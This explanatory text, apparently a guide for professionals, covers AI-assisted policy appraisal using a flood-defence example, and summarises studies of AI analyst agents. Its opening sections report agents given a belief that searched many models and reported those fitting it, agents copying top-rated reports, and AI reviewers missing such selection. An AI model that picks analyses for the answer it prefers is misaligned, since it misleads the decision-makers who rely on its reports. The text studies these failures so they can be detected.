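Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving an AI agent a stated belief could be enough to change its results. They chose four disputed questions, including whether coffee affects health and whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, and wrote two opposing personas for each. Each persona was a short paragraph stating a belief and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, with no request for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The researchers ran 20 agents per persona, 160 in all.

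The opposing personas reported different results on all four questions. On immigration, the average gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who used the same data. Shuffling the immigration figures to remove any real link with attitudes to welfare reduced the gap but did not eliminate it, so the agents' choices alone could produce one. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, similarly propose altering the data in reasonable ways to check whether an AI system can tell signal from noise.

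Miao and colleagues could see how the gap developed because they kept every model the agents tried. The gap was close to zero in the first round, widened as the agents saw their results and decided what to try next, and widened again when they chose a model to report. Analyses using the number of immigrants living in a country tended to show a negative effect on support for welfare, while those using the number arriving tended to show a positive one. Each persona favoured the measure that suited its belief. When agents with opposing personas found the same negative association, the anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them.

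This long search may explain why beliefs mattered more here than in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. An agent that has to produce 100 models and report one has many chances to favour a particular answer.

Most of the reported analyses nevertheless looked sound. A different AI system reviewed all 160 and passed 137 (86%). Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics also reviewed each analysis in a sample of 40, and a majority passed 31 (78%). These rates need some caution because the human reviewers agreed with each other only weakly, and an AI agent had corrected some statistical problems before the AI review.

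Both sets of reviewers read a summary of the chosen analysis, with about as much detail as a published paper would give. They did not see the other 99 models. A reviewer who sees only the summary can judge whether an analysis is acceptable, but cannot tell whether someone chose it for its answer. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so twenty attempts would cost less than $34.

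### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for multiverse value, to detect selection of this kind. It measures how extreme a reported result is compared with the results of other acceptable analyses of the same data. A p-value, by contrast, concerns what would happen if the same analysis were run on new data.

Let *t* be the reported result, and let *T* be the result of an acceptable analysis drawn at random from a stated population of analyses. Then:

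m = 2 × the smaller of Pr(*T* ≤ *t*) and Pr(*T* ≥ *t*)

If 15 out of 1,000 acceptable analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 2 × 0.015, or 0.03. Doubling allows for extreme results in either direction, as in a two-sided test.

Nobody can list every acceptable analysis, so Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with a method they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they ran 20 agents with each of three personas: favourable to immigration, hostile to it and neutral. They recorded all of the roughly 6,000 models the agents fitted, and had 4,392 results left after removing those that were unusable or failed an AI review. To calculate the m-value of a reported result, they find the share of these results at or above it and the share at or below it, then double the smaller share. The whole reference set cost about $100.

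They used it to assess 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the human analyses had been random draws from the same population, about 5% would have had m-values below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant human results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also mean that human researchers use good methods that the AI agents rarely try.

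The m-value therefore cannot show that an analysis is wrong. If 99 of 100 AI-run flood appraisals left out the wall's upkeep costs, the one that included them could have an m-value of 0.02 and still be the best of them.

A high m-value doesn't make a recommendation safe either. In the flood grid, the wall's reported lead is £2.4m. Two of the four cells show a lead at least that large, and three show a lead no larger. If every cell counts equally, the m-value is 2 × 2/4 = 1, the highest possible. The reported lead is typical, yet the recommendation reverses in half the cells. The m-value can help expose a result someone picked for its answer, but the professional still needs the grid to see what would change the advice.

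### Why AI analysts disagree

Gao and Xiao traced much of the disagreement between AI analysts to particular analytical choices. They gave 150 AI agents ten years of trading data on a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each agent tested six hypotheses about the market. The three rounds of work cost $1,558 in total.

When agents estimated whether trading volume had changed, the typical agent that counted shares found a fall of 4.6% a year, while the typical agent that counted dollars found a rise of 6.1%. Every estimate was statistically significant. Both answers can be right, because if the price rises by 11% in a year and the number of shares traded falls by 4.6%, the value of the shares traded rises by about 6%. The choice between shares and dollars explained 95% of the variance between the agents' estimates.

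A reader who knew about this fork could resolve the disagreement by deciding which kind of volume mattered. But not every question had such a dominant fork. For one measure of trading costs, the most influential fork explained only 14% of the variance.

In the second round, each agent received written comments and ratings from two AI reviewers and revised its report. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the spread of results barely changed because the revisions had no common direction. Across the six hypotheses, 28% of the estimates moved towards the middle of the group and 36% moved away from it. When several measures are defensible, a reviewer can find a real weakness in each, so an agent that follows the advice may only exchange one defensible measure for another.

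In the third round, each agent saw the five reports with the highest ratings. Among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%. Gao and Xiao attribute this mainly to imitation. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents using one measure switched to the measure in the top reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. If the top reports had contained a persuasive argument for one measure, the agents should have moved in the same direction.

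An office can easily repeat this experiment by accident. If a professional gives an AI system last year's approved appraisal as an example, several new appraisals may agree with one another because the system copied that example each time.

Agents may also agree because the model they run on tends to choose the same method. For market efficiency, all 50 agents running on Claude Opus chose one kind of measure, while 87% of the 100 running on Claude Sonnet chose another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first round with 35 agents running on OpenAI models, 34 of them measured trading volume by counting shares. Their estimates were much closer together than those of the Claude agents, but only because nearly all of them had made the same choice. Running one model repeatedly is therefore a weaker test than running several models.

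### Testing ten published papers

Because so many agents kept finding the same decision points, Gao and Xiao next had one AI agent list them. A second agent rated every option as valid, questionable or invalid before anyone had seen its result. A third ran the resulting grid of analyses, and a fourth reviewed the code. Gao and Xiao did this for ten papers from a leading management journal and obtained 1,755 estimates, at a median cost of $56 per paper.

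A paper's conclusion counted as surviving a specification if the effect kept its published direction and remained statistically significant. The share of specifications that a conclusion survived ranged from none to most. Effects usually kept their direction but often lost significance.

For one paper, all 216 specifications gave an effect in the published direction, although the typical effect was about half the published size. The conclusion survived in 58% of the specifications that used the paper's definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. Gao and Xiao call this difference of 56 percentage points the fork's invalidation rate. In the flood grid, the wall is the better option in every cell where it holds and in none where it fails, so the invalidation rate for that fork is 100 points. The rate for whether to count business interruption is zero.

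Agreement among specifications can also be misleading when they share a flaw. Another paper's conclusion held in 91 of 192 specifications (47%), but 90 of those 91 also showed an apparent effect before the event that was supposed to cause it.

The published papers contained little or no discussion of many of the analytical choices that most affected the results. Five of the ten papers contained a specific claim about robustness or diagnostics that their own data did not support. Where researchers had identified an important choice and given reasons for it, the tests often supported their decision. The ten papers were not a random sample, so these findings don't show how often published research is fragile.

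### Who decides what is defensible

The result of a multiverse analysis depends on which specifications the analyst includes. Balaji and colleagues recount Del Giudice and Gangestad's warning that a multiverse full of arbitrary alternatives becomes an analytic "black hole". An opponent of the flood wall could add a dozen far-fetched ways for it to fail and report that it loses in most specifications, while a supporter could call the recommendation robust after leaving out every specification in which the wall fails.

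Statistical expertise only partly settles the matter. For one of the ten papers Gao and Xiao examined, their AI validator chose a significance test under which the conclusion held in none of the 180 specifications. A second company's model chose a different test, under which the conclusion held in 38% of them. The two models reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. Gao and Xiao found that models tended to agree where textbooks give a settled answer and to disagree where several methods are defensible.

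Important forks may also be missing. In the trading study, all 150 agents estimated a trend over the whole period. None used the method based on relative changes that 58% of the teams in the original human study chose, though the wording of the instructions may have discouraged it. In one of the ten papers, the second model never proposed a correction for an existing trend. Survival was 46% with that model's specifications, compared with 10% when every specification included the correction.

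The flood grid has a gap of this kind because it assumes the wall costs nothing to maintain. Adding £0.1m a year for upkeep creates four more cells, and the wall ranks first in only one of them, the one where the wall holds and the council counts business interruption. Whether the wall holds no longer decides the ranking by itself.

Researchers can look for missing forks by reading the code of finished analyses instead of starting from a prepared list. Balaji and colleagues did this with an AI-assisted system, ForkSCOPE, for 204 AI and 19 human analyses of the red-card data. They found 317 forks, though repeated runs on the same input found between about 281 and 317. They called 17 of the 317 pivotal because at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and those analyses divided substantially between the options. Of the decisions that analysts made most often, 60% had no counterpart in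 the earlier researchers' list of forks. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report.

All these studies rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. This has some value, since the reviewing agents in Gao and Xiao's ten assessments found five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy. But an auditor may miss the same errors as the analyst. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, the auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own model's runs and 26% to 48% of the other models' runs. Its own model may have done better work, or the auditor may have accepted familiar methods too readily. In Miao and colleagues' study, the reviewer was a different company's model, and it agreed with the human majority on 28 of 40 analyses.

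In an appraisal, people outside the analysis team are often best placed to judge a fork. Engineers can say whether a wall could realistically fail in extreme floods, and the council can say whether lost trade counts as damage. The professional should record both answers before running the grid, when nobody yet knows which option the answers will support.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The studies by Miao and colleagues, Gao and Xiao, and Balaji and colleagues are preprints, released before journal review. Balaji and colleagues' preprint contains at least one mistake, crediting Miao and colleagues' 86% pass rate to Bertran, Fogliato and Wu. Gao and Xiao have kept the names of the ten papers in their study and the full assessments confidential to protect the original researchers, so outsiders cannot yet check the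 verdicts.

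## Stating the trade-offs behind a recommendation

Sensitivity tests can show how secure the wall's £2.4m lead is, but not whether the council should care most about what that lead measures. Recommending the wall means advising the council to spend an extra £25m at the start and go without new ponds and woodland upstream, in return for less flood damage. Anyone who recommends it has decided how much each of these is worth compared with the others, perhaps without noticing.

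### Where the weighing happens

Every appraisal needs a rule for scoring the options, known as its objective function. The flood appraisal ranks them by net present value. It could have used the benefit-cost ratio, which is the present value of the benefits divided by the present value of the costs:

Wall: 49.9 ÷ 40 = 1.25

Scheme: (1.2 × 24.945) ÷ (15 + 0.3 × 24.945) = 29.9 ÷ 22.5 = 1.33

By this measure the catchment scheme is better. Net present value ranks options by total gain, while the ratio ranks them by gain per pound, which matters more if the council has other good uses for the £25m. The scheme's ratio rises to 1.50 if the analyst subtracts upkeep from its benefits instead of adding it to its costs. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) tells analysts to explain such ambiguities. *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) says the Treasury does not endorse minimum ratios that a project must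 reach.

The weighing can also happen earlier, when somebody decides which options to compare. Suppose a lower wall would cost £25m and avoid £1.5m of damage a year. Its net present value would be 1.5 × 24.945 − 25 = £12.4m, more than either option in the appraisal. Leaving it out assumes that the council would not accept some extra flooding to save £15m, but nobody has asked the council.

Readers can also check which effects have no price, because an appraisal counts those as zero. This appraisal puts no value on the scheme's ponds and woodland, which would need to be worth about £98,000 a year to bring the scheme level with the wall. If 10,000 people live nearby, that is less than £10 a year per person. HM Treasury suggests using this kind of break-even figure, called a switching value, for benefits that are hard to price.

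When analysts do set a price, their method can favour some people over others. One method, hedonic pricing, estimates the value of green space from how much more people pay for houses near it. But house prices also depend on what buyers can afford, so the same woodland may get a lower value in a poor area than in a rich one. Surveys can instead ask people what they would be willing to pay, but the Treasury considers them even less reliable and recommends them only when there are no robust data on what people actually do.

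### A weight for poorer villages

Adding up the damage in pounds treats a pound lost by a poor household as no worse than a pound lost by a rich one. Suppose the wall protects the town, while all the damage that the scheme avoids would have happened in poorer villages. The council might want to give that damage a weight, *w*, greater than 1. To find the weight at which the two options are equal, the professional sets the scheme's weighted net present value equal to the wall's:

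(1.2*w* − 0.3) × 24.945 − 15 = 9.89

1.2*w* − 0.3 = 24.89 ÷ 24.945 = 0.998

*w* = 1.298 ÷ 1.2 = 1.08

The scheme is the better option at any weight above about 1.08. The £0.3m upkeep has no weight because the council pays for it, not the villagers.

HM Treasury's formula for such weights helps to show whether 1.08 is a lot:

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

Both incomes are adjusted for the size and make-up of households. A technical review for the Department for Transport gives the value of an extra pound to someone with income *Y* as *Y*^−μ, where μ is essentially the same elasticity as in the discount rate. Dividing the value for the group by the value at the national median gives the Treasury's formula, with μ set at 1.3. The Treasury took that figure from 2008 research by Layard and colleagues.

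A weight of 1.08 implies a median income 6% below the national median. If the villages' median income is actually 10% below, their weight is 1.15 and the scheme's net present value rises from £7.5m to £11.8m, above the wall's £9.9m.

Several assumptions affect this result:

- The value of μ. HM Treasury uses 1.0 when it sets the discount rate. With 1.0, the villages' median income would have to be 7.5% below the national median before the scheme drew level. With 1.5, another published estimate, 5% would be enough.
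- The town's income. The calculation gives the town a weight of 1, which is right only if its median income matches the national one. If the town is 3% below the national median, its own weight is 1.04 and the villages would have to be about 10% below.
- The villages' share of the benefits. If half of the avoided damage is in the town, the villages need a weight of 1.16, which corresponds to a median income 11% below the national one.
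- Who keeps the benefits. If landlords raise rents once the villages are safer, poorer tenants lose part of their gain. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how benefits can pass into other markets in this way.

The professional can look up the incomes, but neither they nor the AI system has the authority to decide how much more a villager's loss should count. The value of 1.3 is Treasury policy for government departments, and many English councils have adopted the Green Book in their own rules. The Treasury does not require weights in every appraisal, but analysts who use them must show the weighted and unweighted results together. The decision-makers, in this case the elected councillors, are then responsible for balancing distribution against cost, risk and everything else. Leaving out weights has the same effect as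 using a weight of 1, so if an appraisal never mentions them, whoever wrote it has made that choice for the councillors.

### Weights that come with the model

An AI system's training partly determines how much weight it gives to different considerations. This can affect which consequences it counts, which options it proposes and how it words its advice, even when nobody has asked it to weigh anything.

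*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested 20 language models in a simulation where each model distributed tasks among the members of a community and had to balance return on investment against equality. Most favoured the group's total output, which produced severe inequality. The results can differ when researchers ask models about values directly. In *Are We Aligned?* (2025), most models ranked fairness above performance. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), most were more likely than people to call a division fair if nobody would prefer someone else's share, and less likely to accept the other kinds of division. These studies used different models and tasks, so they do not prove that any one model is inconsistent. But a professional who wants to know how a system weighs equality should examine its recommendations rather than rely on its answers to questions about fairness.

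Park (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements, examined how far an organisation can move these weights in *Behavioural feasible set*. Park uses "alignment" for the training by which a vendor steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations the model can realistically give after that training.

The first experiment used 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, tests at a food factory show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The company can continue production and monitor the levels, or stop and find the source. Park expected alignment to favour cautious options like the second. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times with no added pressure, then 50 times under each of three pressures: duties to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition from rivals. Park counted a reversal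 when a model that had chosen the cautious option at least half the time without pressure chose it less than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas where it initially favoured the cautious option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
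| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Neither commercial model reversed on physical safety or honesty. On the welfare of third parties, GPT reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%, so an organisation's choice of vendor could determine whether it ever sees a recommendation for the other option.

Park also calculates how far a model has to move before it reverses. If *p* is the probability that it initially chooses the cautious option, the distance to an even split is:

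distance = −½ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*))

This distance is 0.51 when *p* is 0.90, 1.61 when it is 0.99 and 2.76 when it is 0.999. The aligned Llama model reversed at least once in two of the four dilemmas with distances below 0.3, and in none of the nine with distances above 1.0. Park predicted this pattern, though a nearly even split should be easier to reverse anyway.

Park concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem. The experiment only weakly supports this, because each pressure was a short, general statement. The crisis one, for example, was a warning of bankruptcy within months unless the company cut costs. An organisation could give a system much more specific reasons. Refusing to change can also be good advice, since a company in financial trouble still shouldn't sell contaminated food. The Llama comparison is the best evidence that training causes the rigidity, but the model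 is small, and before alignment it chose the cautious option 49% of the time overall, so some of its flexibility may have been closer to guessing.

In the second experiment, the two versions of Llama ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions. The version before alignment put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. After alignment, the figures were 28% and 42%. Park converted the rankings into weights and measured their distance from equal weights, which can be at most 0.40. The distance was 0.32 before alignment and 0.30 after, so alignment mostly changed which groups ranked highest and left the weights almost as unequal as before.

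Other studies found that models' trade-offs changed easily, though not always for good reasons. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, limiting the length of the answer changed how models allocated resources. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred the prices that models put on features of a trip from the options they chose. Hints that the user liked expensive options could push those prices to extremes. The weight a system gives each consideration may therefore change with irrelevant details of the prompt but stay the same when an organisation's priorities change.

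Telling a system to ignore a value may not remove its influence. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a system that lets users set the weight of any value to zero, but warns that the underlying model's implicit values will still affect the output.

### Choices hidden in the question

An AI system settles some trade-offs when it interprets the question. "Protect the town" could mean preventing the most damage in pounds or protecting the people who would find it hardest to recover. The system can choose one meaning and answer fluently without mentioning the other.

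In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a system that shows users the choices behind an answer. It applies the idea of multiverse analysis to open-ended questions. For "Should we fear death?", the user first decides how to approach the question, for example by asking whether death takes something valuable from the person who dies, or by starting from the experience of facing mortality. Each choice leads to further questions and eventually to an answer. The user can go back and choose differently, or start from an answer and trace the choices that led to it.

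One AI agent writes this tree of decisions, a second checks it and a third repairs any faults. The checks look for problems such as missing options and options that would commit the user to more than they state. Ye and colleagues developed the checks with a philosophy professor, an AI alignment researcher and a poet. The checks agreed with the expert 91% of the time on test cases that weren't used to develop them. The trees for a philosophical question have an average of 60 decisions and 140 answers.

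Fifteen students tried the system, five in each of three fields. The philosophy students developed a position with ChatGPT and wrote a short essay, then explored the tree and revised the essay. One reversed their answer, two changed a definition or a conclusion, one reorganised the essay around different readings of the question, and one only added open questions. Another five students wrote guidelines for how an AI assistant should respond to a difficult request, first after ranking four sample answers and again after using the tree. Two changed what they considered the ideal response, and the other three added reasons, factors or an offer of help. One of them noticed that a single early assumption had undermined a whole group of answers. Four of the five poetry students said they had learned something from the tree, and none said they had learned anything from ChatGPT.

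Seeing more of the choices didn't always make people more confident. Among the five who wrote guidelines, three became more confident and two became less confident. One said, "the fact that I've gotten more clarity makes me less confident." A philosophy student called the system "overwhelming", and another worried about losing sight of the original question.

The study is small, and every participant used the new system second, so some revisions may have come from spending more time on the question. It also did not test a policy decision. Still, it suggests that a council should see the few choices that change the answer rather than the whole tree.

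### Writing the trade-offs down

The professional can start by listing the objectives and asking the council to correct the list. For the flood defence, the list might include preventing damage, protecting people who can't afford repairs, leaving money for other projects and improving the countryside. The professional then notes how each option performs on each objective, including objectives that have no price.

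The recommendation should next list who gains and who loses, including people who will pay later. Under the wall, households and firms in the town gain, farms downstream may get more water, and the villages get nothing. The scheme protects the villages but leaves more damage in the town, and somebody has to give up land for the ponds.

The professional should then make the best honest case for at least one rejected option. For the scheme, it could read:

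"The catchment scheme costs £25m less at the start and avoids more damage per pound spent. It protects poorer villages, which the wall does not. It also creates ponds and woodland, which the appraisal does not value. If the council thinks a pound of damage in the villages matters at least 9% more than a pound in the town, the scheme is the better option even without counting the woodland."

A colleague who prefers the scheme would be a good person to write or check this. Park cites work by Dewatripont and Tirole on why organisations use advocates. Each advocate selects the evidence that helps their side, but competition between them limits this.

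Finally, the professional marks each weight as a fact, a policy or the machine's default. The assumptions log supplies most of the answers.

| Weight | Value used | What it is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by net present value | The only measure | The professional's choice, made in the prompt | The council |
| Damage in the villages compared with damage in the town | 1 | Machine's default | The council |
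| Villages' median income | 10% below the national median | Fact, with a margin of error | Nobody, though better data may correct it |
| μ in the formula for weights | 1.3, if the council uses weights | Policy | HM Treasury |
| Ponds and woodland | £0 | Machine's default | The council, once it has evidence of their value |
| Farms downstream | £0 | Machine's default | The council, once someone has modelled the river |
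| Discount rate | 3.5% | Policy, but out of date | HM Treasury |

The first row fits none of the three labels, but it needs the council's agreement as much as the machine's defaults do.

If the AI system gave a recommendation without showing a formula, the professional can try to infer its weights by changing the request. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* recommends randomising the order of the options and checking that the implied trade-offs make sense. A system that recommends whichever flood defence is listed first, or favours the wall more when its price goes up, is not weighing the council's objectives.

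### One recommendation or a choice

People who write and use appraisals disagree about whether an analyst should recommend one option.

The Green Book tells analysts to identify "a single preferred option" and present it to decision-makers. The main argument for this is that decision-makers have little time. Park summarises research, dating from Herbert Simon's work in 1955, which holds that managers can search and evaluate only so much, so they settle for options that are good enough. Later work by Ocasio treats attention as scarce, so that organisations often go wrong by failing to notice a problem. On this view, a council given two flood defence options and seven weights has to finish the analyst's work itself. A single recommendation also gives the council a definite conclusion to challenge, whereas an analyst who only describes the options has none to defend.

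The opposing view is that a single recommendation makes a political or managerial choice on behalf of the person responsible for it. Park cites research on how people who select and frame information can limit the conclusions others reach, and argues that whoever proposes the options can gain real authority even when managers still approve the decision. An organisation divided over safety and cost may also be glad to use an AI system to settle the argument, because its answer looks technical. Park suggests that the organisation could then lose the ability to resolve such conflicts itself, though the experiments did not test this. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) raises the related concern that AI advice could gradually shift how large numbers of people make decisions if it favours opportunity and autonomy over care and stable relationships. Its evidence comes from forced choices by a small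 set of models.

The Green Book contains both positions, since it also leaves the final balancing to decision-makers. Whether the positions conflict depends on the weights. If the wall were better under every weight the council could reasonably choose, recommending it would not pre-empt the council's judgment. In this appraisal, a weight of 1.08 reverses the ranking, so an unqualified recommendation would decide for the council how much the villages matter.

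The professional can still give clear advice: "We recommend the wall if you give damage in the villages and the town equal weight. If you give damage in the villages at least 9% more weight, we recommend the scheme." The council can read this in a few seconds, and the choice of weight stays with elected councillors. Giving clear advice is harder when several weights could reverse the result, because a recommendation with six conditions is difficult to use. The professional then has to decide which one or two weights to put first, and should tell the council which others could also change the advice.

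## Explaining the long-term implications

The flood wall costs £25m more than the catchment scheme at the start and brings £1.1m more in net benefits each year after that. Whether the extra £25m is worth spending depends on how many years the appraisal counts and how heavily it discounts the later ones. The AI system chose a sixty-year appraisal period and a 3.5% discount rate, and the council has not discussed either.

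### The time horizon and the discount rate

The wall has the higher net present value if £1.1m a year is worth more than £25m today. That means £1 a year has to be worth more than 25 ÷ 1.1, or £22.73. Over sixty years at 3.5% it is worth £24.94, so the wall comes out ahead. At 5% it is worth only £18.93:

Wall: 2.0 × 18.93 − 40 = −£2.1m

Scheme: 0.9 × 18.93 − 15 = £2.0m

The ranking switches at a discount rate of about 4.0%. Counting fewer years can also switch it. Over 30 years at 3.5%, £1 a year is worth £18.39 today, which gives the wall a net present value of −£3.2m and the scheme £1.6m. At that rate, the wall takes about 35 years to pay for itself and about 46 to overtake the scheme.

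| Discount rate | Wall, 30 years | Scheme, 30 years | Wall, 60 years | Scheme, 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −£0.8m | £2.6m | £15.4m | £9.9m |
| 3.5% | −£3.2m | £1.6m | £9.9m | £7.5m |
| 5% | −£9.3m | −£1.2m | −£2.1m | £2.0m |

The horizon should reflect how long the defences will last and how long the town will need them, which engineers and planners can estimate. If they expect both options to last forty years, the scheme has the higher value at a discount rate of 3.5%, but the wall's is slightly higher at 3%.

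### The rates now in force

HM Treasury revised the Green Book's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026, and the headline rate is now 3%. The out-of-date rate understated the case for the wall. Applying the new rate to all sixty years increases the wall's lead from £2.4m to £5.4m. It also doubles the upkeep the wall could need before the scheme overtook it, from about £98,000 a year to about £197,000.

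The review behind the change, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), recommended a rate of 3% for the first 30 years, falling to 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. At those rates, the wall would be worth £16.4m and the scheme £10.4m. But according to the University of York, ministers accepted only 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, so the professional should take the later rates from the Green Book, not from the review.

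One source of the old rate is *FCERM grant in aid discount rates price indices and capping*, a government page for publicly funded flood projects, which cites the 2018 Green Book. It limits the lower rate for health and life to risk to life, mental health, the human costs of stress and ill health, and emergency services. Freeman and Groom would replace the separate health rate by converting health effects into money, letting their value grow by about 2% a year and then discounting them like everything else, which gives nearly the same present value.

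Freeman and Groom also want analysts to stop testing different discount rates. HM Treasury's February guidance required a second calculation for appraisals longer than 50 years, leaving out pure time preference (impatience). For the flood appraisal, this would have given £16.3m for the wall and £10.3m for the scheme. Freeman and Groom argue that a present value should be one number, based on the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. For projects that affect later generations, they want analysts to report the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that people can discuss fairness separately.

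This is a good argument against letting each council pick its own rate. A switching value for the rate has a different purpose. It shows the council how much the recommendation depends on the distant future. At 3%, £16.2m of the wall's benefits come after year 30, which is more than its net present value of £15.4m. The council needs to know this whichever rate is official, and a year-by-year list of benefits would not make it obvious.

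### The value of waiting

The appraisal compares building the wall now with starting the scheme now. The council could also wait, which the AI system didn't consider.

Suppose the wall will avoid either £3.0m or £1.0m of damage a year, with equal odds, and ten more years of river records will show which. The average is still £2.0m, so at a 3.5% discount rate the expected net benefit of building now is £9.9m, the average of a £34.8m gain in the high case and a £15.1m loss in the low case.

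If the council waits, it can build only in the high case. It would then spend £40m in year 10, which is £28.4m in present value, and avoid £3.0m of damage a year from year 11 to year 60, which is worth £49.9m:

Waiting: 0.5 × (49.9 − 28.4) + 0.5 × 0 = £10.8m

Waiting leaves the town without a wall for ten years. In the high case this reduces the wall's value by £13.3m, but in the low case the council avoids the £15.1m loss. On average, waiting is £0.9m better.

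The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about development that permanently destroys a natural environment, and they called the benefit of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value". Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that can postpone an investment holds something like a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy but no obligation to. Economists call this approach "real options", and Freeman and Groom recommend it over standard discounting for irreversible effects such as extinction.

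The option to wait is valuable only if the decision is expensive to undo and the council expects to learn something that could change it. If the council could rent flood barriers and return them after a year, it would have no reason to wait ten years for better records.

The result still depends on the same assumptions as before. At the new 3% rate, building now is worth £15.4m and waiting ten years is worth £13.8m, because the benefits lost during the wait count for more and the council saves less by postponing the cost. If the records could settle the question in five years, waiting would again be better, at £17.4m. The calculation also stops in year 60, when a wall built in year 10 would still have ten years of life left. Counting those years would raise the value of the ten-year wait to £16.0m at 3%, just above the value of building now.

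None of these figures includes deaths or injuries during the wait, which would be irreversible as well. The council might also be able to start the scheme now and decide about the wall later. To value that plan, someone would have to work out how much of the damage prevented by the scheme would also be prevented by the wall.

### How an analysis goes out of date

An appraisal that was sound when the council received it can later become misleading. One cause is data drift, in which the world, or how people measure it, changes and the original data becomes a poor guide to the present. For example, if heavier rainfall raised the yearly chance of the £20m flood from 1% to 2%, that flood would add £0.4m to the average yearly damage instead of £0.2m.

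The discount rate went out of date in this way. It was based on growth of 2% a year, the average between 1949 and 1999. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.5%, broadly in line with the past 50 years and with official long-term forecasts. The government made no significant change to its discounting rules for 25 years, so appraisals kept using the old figure long after 1999.

A vendor can also update or withdraw the AI model. Entering the original prompt again may then produce a different appraisal, and the user may not know whether new evidence about the river or the new model caused the difference. The difference can be large, as it was between the Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet agents in Gao and Xiao's trading study. A professional who has kept the data, spreadsheet and code can at least repeat the calculation, even if nobody can repeat the process that produced it.

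Finally, a decision can change the data that later analyses use. Suppose the council builds the wall and it reduces the town's flood claims almost to zero. Fifteen years later, another AI system uses those claims to estimate the risk of flooding, finds hardly any, and recommends cutting the maintenance budget. The claims are accurate, but they describe a town with a working wall, and the council needs to know what would happen without one. Developers may also have built houses behind the wall because the area looked safe, so a failure would cause more damage than before.

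More data from the same town will not correct this error. The professional has to record that the wall affected the claims, and estimate the risk from data the wall did not affect, such as rainfall or the river's flow upstream.

### Expiry dates and triggers

An expiry date is the date after which nobody should rely on an analysis without checking it again, and a trigger is an event that brings that check forward. The University of York reports that the government has committed to reviewing the discount rate every five years, so the rate now has an expiry date. Freeman and Groom also recommend triggers for an earlier review, such as a material change in growth forecasts or a sustained period of negative real yields on government bonds (returns below inflation).

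Watching for sudden events and setting a fixed review date are both useful, because someone watching only for a sudden event can miss a slow change, and the review date may come too late after a sudden one.

The professional can set the expiry date by asking when better evidence will replace each assumption that could reverse the recommendation, and choosing the earliest date. If the builder's quote is valid for six months and new flood maps are due in two years, the appraisal expires in six months. The switching values provide the triggers. For the flood appraisal at 3% over sixty years, they are:

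| Assumption | Value used | Check the recommendation if |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building the wall | £40m | A quote exceeds £45.4m |
| Damage the wall avoids each year | £2.0m | A new estimate is below £1.80m |
| Upkeep of the wall each year | None | Engineers expect more than £197,000 |
| Life of both options | 60 years | Engineers expect fewer than 39 years |
| Discount rate | 3% | HM Treasury changes it |

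Two smaller changes can together put the scheme ahead, so the professional should set the actual triggers closer to the values used and name someone to watch for each one.

The expiry date matters most before the council signs the construction contract. After signing, the council cannot recover most of the £40m, so a new appraisal can only inform later decisions, such as how much to spend on maintenance or whether to raise the wall.

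### When an office relies on AI for years

Some consequences appear only after an office has used AI-generated analyses many times. If an AI system leaves out the upkeep of one flood wall, the council has a £100,000 gap in its yearly budget. If it does this for twenty flood defences of that size, the gap is £2m a year. The same mistake repeated in every appraisal adds up, whereas mistakes by different analysts may partly cancel out.

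An experienced analyst would probably notice the missing upkeep. But if AI systems do most of the analysis, experienced analysts may lose some of that ability, and new ones may never acquire it. Researchers have studied both possibilities, mostly outside economics and policy.

The risk for beginners has some experimental support. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers, most of them junior, to work with an unfamiliar programming library either with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. Some who asked it for explanations still did well on the quiz, but they had chosen to work that way and may already have been more motivated to learn.

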